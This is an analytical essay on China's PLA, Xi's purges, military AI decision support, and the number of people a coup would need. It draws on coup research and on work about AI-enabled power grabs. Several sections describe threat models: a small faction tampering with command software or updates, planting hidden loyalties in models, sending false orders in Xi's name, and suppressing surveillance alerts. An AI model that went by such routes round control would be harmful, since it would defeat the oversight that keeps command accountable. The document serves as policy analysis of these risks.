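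A coup by programmers alone is unlikely in the PLA as it is now, because somebody else would still have to supply armed men. A more realistic threat is a faction that includes a senior officer with some troops, somebody in the General Office who knows where Xi is and what he has been told, and a few people with access to the network. They would have to find and trust one another, knowing that any of them might inform on the rest, which is a real obstacle that coup plotters have always faced. Once they had formed the faction, AI would mainly reduce the number of other officers they needed to approach.

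### Party committees share control

A technical unit has a Party committee and a political commissar like any other, so its commander should not be able to change an important system privately. The Party also teaches officers to be suspicious of anyone who might try. Mulvenon quotes a Party journal that lists "cultivating personal power" and "making a decision without authorization" among the things never to allow.

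Committees would help against open misconduct. If a commander wanted to give a friend permission to issue orders, several people would have to agree or at least learn of it, and any of them could report it. Anyone who bypassed the committee would be taking a serious risk.

Software updates are harder for a committee to supervise. Its members would see a description of the change, some test results and a recommendation, and few could tell whether the description was true. They would probably rely on the unit's best engineer, who might be the person they should be supervising. Committee approval could make a bad change look safer, since anyone who questioned it later would be questioning a Party decision. More commissars with technical training would reduce the problem, though they might depend on the same small community of experts for their careers.

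### Rival offices watch one another

Leaders who fear their own forces often divide them, and a chairman could do the same with the command channel. One body could write the software, another test it and a third install it, while a fourth kept records that the others could not edit. Important orders could require confirmation through two networks with separate staffs. A plotter in any one office would need help from a rival office that would gain from exposing the plot.

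The PLA already divides some command authority. Since the breakup of the Strategic Support Force, no single officer below the commission has led all of its former units, so a faction would have to win over more than one commander to gain the control Ju Qiansheng had as head of the force.

Division works only while the offices stay rivals, and Guo and Xu, the paired vice chairmen, did not. The discipline inspectors, who should be watching everyone, are now led by men who rose together. The inspectors also spent their careers on bribery cases, so they could find a network engineer's secret bank account but might miss what the engineer had done to the network. AI could help them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that better surveillance and lie detection might expose a group plotting a coup. But whoever ran those tools could exempt a friend from scrutiny.

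Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but the chairman responsibility system puts one person in command of the whole military. Even with better inspectors, China could therefore divide control only below the chairman. Anyone who captured the chairman's own office could then give orders to everyone who shared that control. The General Office, for example, might be able to tell both the network force and the inspectors, in Xi's name, to stop asking questions.

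This makes division a good safeguard against a corrupt supplier or an ambitious network commander, but a weaker one against the people who speak for Xi. To guard against them, other offices would need the right to check with him in person about orders given in his name. Xi may be reluctant to grant that right, since offices could also use it as an excuse to delay those orders.

### Duplicate systems

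The PLA could buy critical AI from several independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for governments, so that a flaw or a hidden loyalty in one product does not reach the whole force. The PLA project that had to work with four Chinese model families shows that using several suppliers is practical, although it was meant to help staff write software, not to detect disloyalty.

Duplicate systems protect the army only if they are independent. Davidson and colleagues point out that many contractors might design their products with the same leading developer's AI, and so pass on the same weakness. Even two uncompromised systems will sometimes give different answers, and somebody then has to decide which one to rely on. If the General Office made that decision, it would have the same control as before.

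The PLA could also store a trusted version of a model and return to it whenever it suspected tampering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical regime that keeps a saved copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with new copies of it. This would undo any later tampering, provided that the original had not been tampered with and the people guarding it were honest. It would also erase any improvements made since, which would be dangerous in a war against an enemy whose models were getting better every month.

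The cheapest backup to the software is the old system of telephones, written orders and officers who know one another. A theater commander who received a strange order on a screen could call the command center and ask a colleague whether it was real. A small group could not easily corrupt this system because it involves too many people. It would work only if officers still practiced using it and thought it safe to question an order that the software had marked as coming from Xi.

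## The case that AI cannot make up for commanders the leader distrusts

An officer takes a personal risk by telephoning to question a strange order or by telling Beijing that the information on its screens is wrong, and purges increase that risk. For this reason, some analysts doubt that AI can give Xi the competent and honest advice he no longer expects from his generals. If they are right, one premise of the argument that AI protects the chairman is false, because he would still depend on what frightened officers chose to report.

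### The substitution thesis

These analysts are responding to the idea that China's leaders want AI to make up for officers whose ability or loyalty they doubt. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who also wrote the CSET study of procurement notices, put this idea forward in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026). They wrote that China's civilian and military leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They thought software that anticipates an enemy's movements might help those leaders overcome their lack of battlefield experience. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained people, but they wrote that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision support instead of relying on its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

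They expected this to run into problems. Commanders who relied too much on computer-generated analysis could misread military and diplomatic signals. The PLA also lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as the electronic signatures of radars and weapons. An enemy could also flood social media with false signals to mislead tools that use open sources.

Others had raised parts of the idea earlier. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* described AI as a substitute for combat experience, since the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Meia Nouwens, writing for NBR in October 2025, suggested that if corruption persisted among senior officers, the leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty.

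AI is a better remedy for weak officers than for disloyal ones. Planning software could help a brigade commander who has never fought, and that commander would want to give it accurate data. But a commander who wanted to deceive Beijing could enter false data and use the software to produce a convincing plan.

There is little evidence that China's leaders want to substitute AI for officers. Procurement notices describe what a tool should do, not why a leader wants it, and Bresnick and colleagues point out that many of the PLA's projects resemble American ones. Xi has been calling for more military AI while removing his most experienced commanders. Lim cites an estimate that officers hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts permanently and nearly half on an interim basis. The timing suggests a link, but the PLA was already enthusiastic about AI in 2018, years before most of these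 removals.

### What the army's newspaper says about commanders

In August 2026 Lim tested the thesis against PLA Daily, the commission's official newspaper, and found almost no support for it there. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify narrower themes. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

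| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| assert a human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 |
| link AI to training data, data quality or related topics | 9 | 77 |

The number of articles asserting the commander's authority more than tripled, and Lim concludes that the newspaper insists on a human at the end of the chain more often as it writes more about intelligent warfare. But most of the increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. The share of articles mentioning AI that assert the commander's authority rose only from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent.

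The method also has a weakness, which Lim partly acknowledges by describing the results as counts of how often the paper frames an issue in a certain way. Neither a person nor an automated classifier assigned articles to the themes. One of Lim's example phrases, "human-in-the-loop", could also appear in an article predicting that humans will eventually leave the loop.

The newspaper's main reason for keeping humans in command is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. It seldom says that commanders matter because they represent the Party, and arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because officers can also use professional language to defend their standing against algorithms or political interference.

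Nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorization, so the institution has kept approving a claim that the paper has printed for eight years. That does not show what officers privately believe or what Xi intends. Lim argues that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, someone is imposing the change on an army that publicly rejects it. But the newspaper belongs to a commission that now consists of Xi and one general, and Xi could presumably have it prepare officers for the change if he wanted to. He may agree with its current message or merely find it useful. Lim's counts are therefore good evidence that China has no announced policy of replacing commanders with AI, but weak evidence against an unannounced one.

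The newspaper has also been less consistent than Lim suggests. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* describes an April 2019 PLA Daily article by three researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science. They wanted to give AI command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, where people react too slowly. They thought AI could also take over some of the planning and target selection for larger operations. Humans would keep strategic decisions and directly command politically sensitive tactical operations. Three months earlier, Li Minghai of the National Defense University had imagined in the same newspaper that AI might one day make strategic decisions without humans.

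A few articles from 2019 do not overturn a count of thousands, but the three researchers' proposal shows that a human commander can keep the final say over a war while software runs much of the fighting. The newspaper's formula also does not specify which commander decides. If Xi, as commander-in-chief, made every important decision from an AI summary and his generals only carried them out, a human commander would still have final authority.

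### How fear turns into confident bad advice

Lim's second objection would apply even if PLA Daily supported substituting AI for commanders. Decision support software needs information about the army, and much of that information comes from officers who have seen their superiors disappear.

Suppose a plan for a landing depends on ten brigades, each with 100 armored vehicles, of which only 60 work. Each brigade commander fears that a bad figure would hurt his career, so he reports 90. His political commissar supports the report because a bad figure would harm them both. A planning system in Beijing adds up the reports and counts 900 working vehicles when there are 600. If the landing needs 800, the system may wrongly indicate to Xi that he has enough.

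Ordinary mistakes would do less damage, because some commanders would report too many vehicles and others too few, and the errors would partly cancel out. Fear pushes nearly all the reports in the same direction, so collecting reports from more brigades would make the estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate.

False reports do further harm if engineers train a model on old ones. A system trained on invented exercise results could learn that brigades with certain figures usually win, or that 90 working vehicles is normal. If one honest commander then reported 60, the software might flag his brigade for inspection first, which would give other commanders a reason not to report honestly.

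An experienced general who had led such brigades might not believe the figure of 900. Software could also detect the problem if it had another source to compare with the reports. Without one, it would give Xi a precise number, and Lim expects the error to reach him "in the guise of automated certainty". The Foreign Policy Research Institute made a similar argument more than a year earlier. It was concerned that intelligence officers avoid contradicting the leadership and so supply AI with sanitized reports, which could lead Beijing to overrate its chances in a war over Taiwan.

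Good evidence supports the beginning of this sequence. The disciplinary regulations the commission issued in late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently thinks units fake both. In PLA Daily, the Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Words for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. But these counts may partly reflect a campaign against false reporting, and they do not measure how common such reporting is.

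The later steps of this argument are inference. No public source describes a PLA system producing bad advice because officers had lied about their units. The prediction is still reasonable, since it requires only that frightened officers exaggerate and that the software uses their reports as accurate data.

### The connection nobody prints

PLA Daily writes often and knowledgeably about bad data. Lim found about 340 articles that connected AI with training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, 71 of them from the first half of 2026. The dangers they describe include a model trained on unbalanced data that could direct fire at secondary targets, and a system that does well in tests but badly in use.

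None of the 57,000 articles says that purges give officers a reason to lie and that their lies could corrupt the army's AI. Lim searched for the idea by pairing words for false reporting with words for AI, training data and pressure, but found only articles on fraud in civilian statistics, enemy manipulation of data and technical flaws.

Lim offers two explanations and says that open sources are not enough to tell which is right. Editors may be unable to print the idea because doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign, or the army may not have noticed the problem. The first is more likely, because officers who read about faked training results on one page and unreliable training data on another could hardly all miss the connection.

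Even if the problem just can't be discussed in print, Lim thinks the army will struggle to fix it, because it cannot debate the problem openly or develop doctrine to deal with it. This may be too pessimistic. The PLA has classified journals and closed meetings, and an engineer can reduce the weight a model gives to readiness reports without publicly explaining why. But the engineer would have to defend that decision if the lower estimate displeased someone.

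### Where sensors would help

The data argument applies less to some kinds of military AI. As Lim acknowledges, systems for targeting, image recognition and tracking submarines work mainly with data from sensors. A local commander's fear of an investigation does not change a sonar recording of a submarine.

Automatic reporting could be a partial remedy. If vehicles transmitted data on engine faults and working hours, the ten brigade commanders could not so easily inflate 60 to 90. The Rocket Force simulator that scores crews from recorded data is a small step in this direction.

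Officers could still cheat by running engines in the parking lot. People would also have to install the sensors, label the images used for training and test the finished product. An officer in charge of a favored project has as much reason to report success as a brigade commander does. An enemy would also try to fool the sensors with decoys.

The larger limitation is that sensors could show Xi a good deal about his army's equipment and location, but little about whether its crews trust their commander or whether a general's plan is sensible. To judge those things he would still need officers' opinions, which the substitution thesis assumes he doubts.

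### Could Xi's own channels catch the lies?

Snape's work suggests an answer to the data argument. The chairman responsibility system's three mechanisms were meant to bring Xi accurate and timely information, so removing the generals around him need not leave him uninformed. In the example of the ten brigades, inspectors might find that a third of the vehicles reported as working did not work. AI could help by comparing thousands of unit reports with inspection results, fuel use and orders for spare parts.

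Inspections are a serious objection to any account in which a false report reaches the top unchallenged, because inspectors advance their careers by finding fraud. But inspections also make it more dangerous to admit a problem. A commander with 40 broken vehicles can report them and face questions now, or hide them and hope that the inspectors visit someone else. Reporting would become more honest only if commanders believed that they would be punished less for bad figures than for false ones.

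The purges have also reached the people who run the channels. Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, points out that they hit both the General Office and the political work system, which manages promotions. Snape concedes that outsiders cannot tell how well the mechanisms work. Their existence is therefore a reason not to assume that Xi is badly informed, but it is not evidence that he is well informed.

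### Three forecasts for the officer corps

How much AI could help also depends on the officers who replace those Xi has removed. Wuthnow, Pierce and Nye, all writing on the website War on the Rocks in early 2026, expect very different things of them.

Wuthnow thinks the disruption will be temporary. A US government report listed 43 generals and admirals as purged since July 2023. Of these, 29 were senior operational commanders, and their loss will probably weaken the PLA for a year or two. Their successors should be better educated and more comfortable with technology. Wuthnow's example is Yang Zhibin, an air force officer who took over the Eastern Theater Command in December 2025 after serving as a deputy commander in three theaters. In this view, the greatest danger of war will come between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, when Xi has more competent generals who are less able to restrain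 him.

If Wuthnow is right, AI would have to fill the gap for only a few years, until the PLA had officers who could use it well. But Wuthnow allows that the new generals may be too intimidated to give Xi bad news, so a capable commander might see the flaw in an optimistic computer forecast and keep quiet.

Pierce (2026), in *The Inevitability of Chinese Military Purges*, expects no such recovery, because corruption is everywhere in the system, the leader needs people to blame for its failures, and he has reason to fear anyone close to him. Pierce therefore expects Xi to keep purging senior officers, including those he appoints to the next commission, and predicts more scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. If this forecast is right, the army will never have a quiet period in which to collect honest data.

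Nye (2026), in *The Mountaintop Mirage*, disputes Wuthnow's forecast. Nye, a Jamestown Foundation fellow writing under a pseudonym, argues that PLA officers get things done through personal networks because the formal system works badly. Zhang Youxia, the son of a founding PLA general, was a 26-year-old company commander in the 1979 war with Vietnam. When his men were pinned down below a fortified hill, he asked for a whole battalion, four times the size of his own unit, to go around it through the jungle. The regimental commander agreed, and the attack succeeded.

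A planning program might have suggested the same maneuver to Zhang, but it could not have given the regimental commander a reason to trust him with a battalion. Nye expects surviving officers to avoid such personal ties, because Xi might interpret them as a faction, and calls the result "atomization". These officers would be harder for a faction to recruit, which helps Xi, but they would also be less likely to take the initiative or tell him the truth.

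Nye supports this with signs that the PLA has slowed down. It held six joint exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. For exercises around Taiwan, forces deployed 12 to 19 days after a political directive, compared with three or four days the year before. These figures are consistent with a frightened officer corps, but diplomacy or differences between the exercises could also explain them, and they don't measure whether officers report honestly.

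Xi's treatment of the next commission will be a better test. If he fills it in 2027 and leaves its members in place for several years, Wuthnow's forecast will look stronger, while another round of removals would support Pierce's. Lim observed in August that Xi could fill the vacancies at a single meeting of the Central Committee, but the October meeting added nobody, so he does not appear to be in a hurry. The three forecasts differ less on the data problem, since all of them allow that Xi may hear too little bad news. They disagree mainly about how capable the officers who withhold it will be.

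### Whether "a human decides" means much

Commanders who keep the final say could reject bad advice from a machine, but they may fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, measured both among future American officers.

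In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The survey also described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

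Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries, including China. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group when they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

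The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The study classed 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct AI advice, compared with 45.1 percent of the public's, though this measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether that adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

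The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a human in the loop will approve whatever the software recommends. It also suggests that training may help, but it cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between.

It is harder to draw conclusions about the PLA. The cadets could see the aircraft, whereas a commander in Beijing cannot see whether 900 vehicles work. The study also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. And the cadets had little to lose, because they were taking part for a little course credit and nobody would have investigated them for disagreeing with the computer.

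A Chinese officer deciding whether to overrule software that Beijing had approved might have to think about how his choice would look afterwards. He could blame the software if he followed it and the result was bad, but if he overruled it and was wrong, he would have to defend his own judgment and perhaps his loyalty. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures that require too much trust in an algorithm could cause errors even without individual bias. Officers who feared their leader might behave as if such a procedure existed.

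The fear could also lead officers to ignore good advice from AI because a superior had already committed himself to a different plan. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, thinks the PLA's centralized decision-making may make it harder to benefit from decision support. Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after, in Kahn and colleagues' account, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

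### The promises of November 2026

The US and Chinese governments now say that humans should stay in control of AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on the military use of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes two versions of the agreement. Under the broader one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, while under the narrower one, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The narrower version might not cover a strike on a single missile launcher.

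Xi's own language was more general. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he urged both countries to address AI's security risks and keep people in control of it. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) reports that the Chinese side had already used similar words about talks in Washington in September. The official list of results from that visit, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no commitment on military decisions.

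By 28 November, neither side had explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Outside enforcement seems unlikely for now, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same occasion (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

China could easily keep the agreement as Bessent describes it, because the chairman responsibility system already requires Xi's approval for troop operations. Xi could approve an attack after reading a two-page summary that software had compiled from false reports, and a human would still have been involved. To protect against bad advice, the two governments would also have to agree on how much time the person approving an attack needs and what independent information that person must have. Such a rule would be much harder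 to verify, and Xi would have to let some officers tell him the summary was wrong.

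## How many people a seizure would need, and the chance of catching them

An officer too frightened to tell Xi that a summary is wrong is also dangerous to invite into a plot, since he may report the invitation to protect himself. Anyone who wanted to take over the army would therefore approach as few people as possible. Centralized AI command could make each of those people easier to catch, but it could also reduce the number a plot needs. Whether the army becomes harder to capture depends partly on which effect is larger.

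### An invented example

Suppose *n* people know about a plot, and each has a probability *q* of exposing it before it begins, whether by informing on the others, making a mistake or being noticed by surveillance. If these exposures are independent, the plot stays secret with probability (1−*q*)^*n*. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for China.

| People who know | Chance of secrecy if *q* is 5% | If *q* is 10% | If *q* is 20% |
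|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 26% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |

If each of twelve plotters has a 5 percent risk of giving the plot away, the chance that it stays secret is 54 percent. If better surveillance doubles the risk per person to 10 percent, that chance falls to 28 percent. But if AI also halves the number of people the plot needs, to six, the chance rises to 53 percent. With three people it is 73 percent, and Beijing would have to increase the risk per person to nearly 19 percent to bring it back down to 54 percent.

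While *q* is small, the chance of catching a plot depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *q*, the expected number of exposures. Twelve people at 5 percent and six people at 10 percent both give 0.6, so halving the number of people nearly cancels out doubling the chance of exposing each one. The net effect of AI therefore depends on how much it helps Beijing watch its officers and how many of them a plot could do without.

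Everyone who knows about the plot counts toward *n*, including people who refuse to join. If half the officers a faction approaches refuse, it has to tell 12 people to recruit six. After the purges, an officer who refuses might fear being punished for keeping quiet, so those who refuse could be the most likely to reveal the plot.

### What the formula leaves out

Exposures are rarely independent, because one seized phone could identify everyone in the plot. In the extreme case, where the plotters are exposed all together or not at all, a *q* of 10 percent leaves a 90 percent chance of secrecy however many people are involved. When the plotters' risks are linked in this way, the formula overstates the chance that a large plot will be discovered.

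The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because *q* may depend on *n*. Twelve people who all talk to one another form 66 pairs, while six form only 15. If surveillance mainly catches conversations, a faction that halves its numbers improves its chance of avoiding detection by more than the table shows.

A small plot may be harder to hold together, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader with sufficiently advanced AI could later replace even close allies with loyal machines. An accomplice who foresaw this would have good reason to inform, so *q* could rise as *n* fell.

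The people responsible for catching plotters may join the plot. Suppose six plotters, each with a 10 percent risk of exposing the plot, recruit an official who can suppress alerts and so halve that risk for each of them. Even if the official adds a 20 percent risk of exposure, the plot's chance of staying secret rises from 53 to 59 percent. A larger plot can therefore be more likely to stay secret than a smaller one if the extra member works in an office that can suppress alerts, such as the discipline inspection body or one of the forces that run the networks.

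The formula covers only secrecy, which does not guarantee success and is not always needed for it. Every officer who bought a promotion from Guo Boxiong or Xu Caihou knew about the trade, but it lasted for years because those officers benefited from it and Hu Jintao did not stop it. The formula applies best to a sudden seizure, in which the plotters need surprise.

### Getting everyone else to go along

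A plot that stays secret until the first day can still fail. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Tom Davidson draws on, treats the attempt itself as a coordination problem in which soldiers back the side they expect to win.

Singh compared this theory with two others. In one, a coup is a battle that the stronger side wins, and in the other it is a kind of election that the more popular side wins. He built a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and studied eight attempts closely, seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers led them to back the likely winner.

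If that holds generally, *n* can be far smaller than the number of soldiers who end up obeying the plotters, because most of those soldiers don't need to know about the plot beforehand. They only need to believe on the day that the coup has already succeeded. Singh found that senior generals are best at creating this belief, because they have the connections and authority to do it, and that coups are more likely to succeed when the ringleaders are of higher rank.

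Later data support him. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, examined 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, counting one as successful if the plotters held power for at least ten days. They sorted the plotters by political position instead of rank. "Elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership as defense ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a ruling council, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, compared with 29 percent for "combat officers", the term for all other plotters.

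In China, software that spots troops moving without orders would work best against a plotter such as a brigade commander, whose chances were already poor. A vice chairman of the CMC might not need to move any troops. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the political scientist Erica De Bruin's observation that, if plotters can coordinate extensively beforehand, "the coup can be accomplished without visible movements of troops at all", with the plotters just announcing that they are in charge.

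The six plotters in the invented example have a 53 percent chance of keeping their plan secret. Combined with these success rates, that would give them roughly a 41 percent chance of winning if they did as well as elite officers, and 15 percent if they did as well as combat officers.

These products are only rough estimates, since plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. In the model, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how strong the regime is. If the model is right, better surveillance in China would reduce the number of attempts, but the remaining attempts might succeed as often as before.

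In the same model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and extra people add nothing. This is consistent with the argument that a few people in the right offices matter more than several regiments, but it isn't evidence for that argument, because the model assumes it. Capozza also concludes that terror protects a regime when it is selective and topples it when it is indiscriminate. Xi's purges could therefore raise *q* as long as officers believe that loyalty keeps them safe, but lower it if they come to expect a purge whatever they do.

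Coups led by senior officials can still fail. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials moved against Mikhail Gorbachev with much more force behind them than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarizes, Yeltsin's side spread the idea that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose soldiers were leaving them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and canceled an attack on the parliament at the last moment. They would not have had to fear disobedience from an automated force that obeyed any properly authenticated order. AI could therefore improve a faction's chance of winning as well as its chance of staying secret.

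### Why rival forces make coups fail

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves by dividing their armed forces. De Bruin studies one version, counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets presidential guards, militarized police or other forces outside military command against the regular army. Her data cover the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who used counterbalancing.

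Counterbalancing may work because plotters find it hard to coordinate with a second force whose leaders they rarely meet. In the secrecy formula, both the number of people they must tell and the risk of telling each one would rise. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) looked for this effect in 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that it was not the main reason counterbalancing worked. The main reason was that some soldiers had an incentive to resist. As The Strategy Bridge explains, members of the second force feared that a new regime would demote or disband them.

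This finding counts against protecting the chairman with machines. Human guards may fight a coup because their jobs depend on the current ruler, the motive De Bruin found most important. Machines have no jobs to lose and would resist only if instructed to, so a faction that could change their instructions would face no resistance from them.

Counterbalancing also has drawbacks. De Bruin did not find that it reduced coup attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The type of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services increased the risk, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin acknowledges that the cause may run the other way, with rulers creating new forces because they already expect a coup. She also found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt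 more likely to escalate into civil war.

China has moved away from counterbalancing, as De Bruin defines it, because Xi has put the People's Armed Police and the new information, space and cyberspace forces directly under the CMC. A provincial plotter would face all of them. But if someone captured the chairman's office, no other leader would have a separate chain of command for ordering these forces to resist.

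### People who only have to stand aside

A plot can also depend on people who learn about it only on the day and then do nothing. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), the political scientist Jack Paine uses this possibility to revise the theory of the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. Paine's disloyal army can either stage a coup or decline to defend the ruler against a popular uprising or a rebellion. Paine argues that dictators' fear of competent armies is not mainly a fear of coups.

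Paine is writing about threats from outside the elite, but inaction would also help a faction inside it. Inaction is nearly impossible to detect ahead of time. A colonel who will stay in his barracks during a seizure next year has sent no messages and attended no meetings, and he may not know yet that he will stay there. Surveillance can raise *q* for the people who plan a seizure, but not for the larger number who let it happen.

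Machines would help the chairman if they fought when soldiers hesitated. However, Davidson argues that a few loyal systems could be enough for a seizure if the rest defaulted to inaction, and this applies to any faction that could change the default. Such a faction might need only the people with access to that setting and enough armed men to hold a few buildings.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that strong foreign threats make soldiers more loyal, because an army that overthrew its government would then have to face those threats itself. By this reasoning, China's rivalry with the United States protects Xi, since few generals would want to split the PLA and then face the US Navy. The protection would be weaker against a faction that quietly took over the command system and kept the army united.

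### How much applies to a Party army

Most of this evidence comes from countries very unlike China. Of the 477 attempts in Albrecht and colleagues' data, 323 took place in sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas, and only 62 in Asia. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that coups are most common in regimes between consolidated democracy and consolidated autocracy, and names China as an example of an institutionalized authoritarian government. He says nobody really knows whether such governments are safer because people accept their rule or because their security services catch plots early.

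Poor countries and countries with a history of coups are also more vulnerable. China is much richer than most of the countries in these studies, and no army officer has seized power there since the Communists took over in 1949. The frequency of coups elsewhere is therefore a poor guide to the risk in China. The success rates are a little more useful, because insiders' advantage probably does not depend on a weak state, but a Chinese vice chairman's chance of success could differ from 76 percent.

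Singh's idea that soldiers want to be on the winning side probably carries over best, but it needs an important change to account for devotion to a supreme leader. Orbach criticizes Singh for relying so heavily on Ghana and dismissing ideology, and gives two examples of armies devoted to such a leader. On 20 July 1944, German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. But both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, and the coup collapsed after the radio announced that he was alive. In February 1936, Japanese junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo while the army's leaders disagreed about what to do. The revolt was doomed once the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

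Officers in these armies cared about what the leader wanted as well as who was winning. The chairman responsibility system pushes PLA officers to do the same. Plotters in China would probably have to silence Xi or appear to speak for him, so they would need particular people, such as those who control his communications. A faction with three generals and the right aide in Xi's office might be stronger than one with 20 generals and nobody there. Silencing a leader can be difficult. Orbach notes that Turkish plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdogan still addressed the country through an aide's iPhone.

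Political commissars are the other large difference. In many of the countries Singh studied, a colonel could bring his regiment into a coup on his own authority. In the PLA, a commissar shares control of the unit and reports through a separate chain. A plot that needs three units would therefore have to win over at least six people instead of three. If each person has a 10 percent chance (*q*) of giving the plot away, its chance of staying secret would fall from 73 to 53 percent. The plotters might also need to win over members of the units' Party committees.

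However, the commissars' own chiefs have sometimes been the danger, as Yang Baibing and Xu Caihou were when they oversaw the army's political work. Someone in such a position could appoint commissars who would cooperate or at least stay silent. The Soviet army also had political officers for decades, and they did not prevent the 1991 coup attempt. Commissars therefore raise *n* more for a commander who plots against the system than for someone who helps run it.

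A false order in Xi's name would get around this protection if it looked genuine to everyone in the unit, because the faction would not need to recruit the commander or the commissar. The two officers would only have to trust the network, so the faction would not need software that could do their work.

### What would show the numbers changing in China

Outsiders cannot observe *n* or *q* directly, and the number of purged generals is a poor substitute. More investigations could mean better detection, more disloyalty or a leader who is more easily alarmed. The absence of known coup attempts is also weak evidence, because Beijing might hide the plots it stopped, and a successful faction might present its takeover as a normal change of leadership.

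Several developments would suggest that a seizure needed fewer people:

- the Joint Operations Command Center sends orders straight to armed drones in an exercise, without a theater staff or unit commander in between
- one office writes, tests and installs the command software, or one official can approve an update alone
- the army gives automated units the job of guarding the leadership or the command center

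The public record so far contains no clear example of any of these. Norinco's strike system comes closest to the first, but a person still gives the command to fire.

One sign that plotters had become easier to catch would be a court convicting an officer after software compared his unit's movements with approved orders, or investigators charging a network engineer with altering reports and explaining how they found out. Faster detection would be another sign. Xu joined the commission in 1999 and did not fall until 2014, so exposing a similar network within a year or two would be a large improvement. Requiring rival offices to confirm important orders could also raise *q*.

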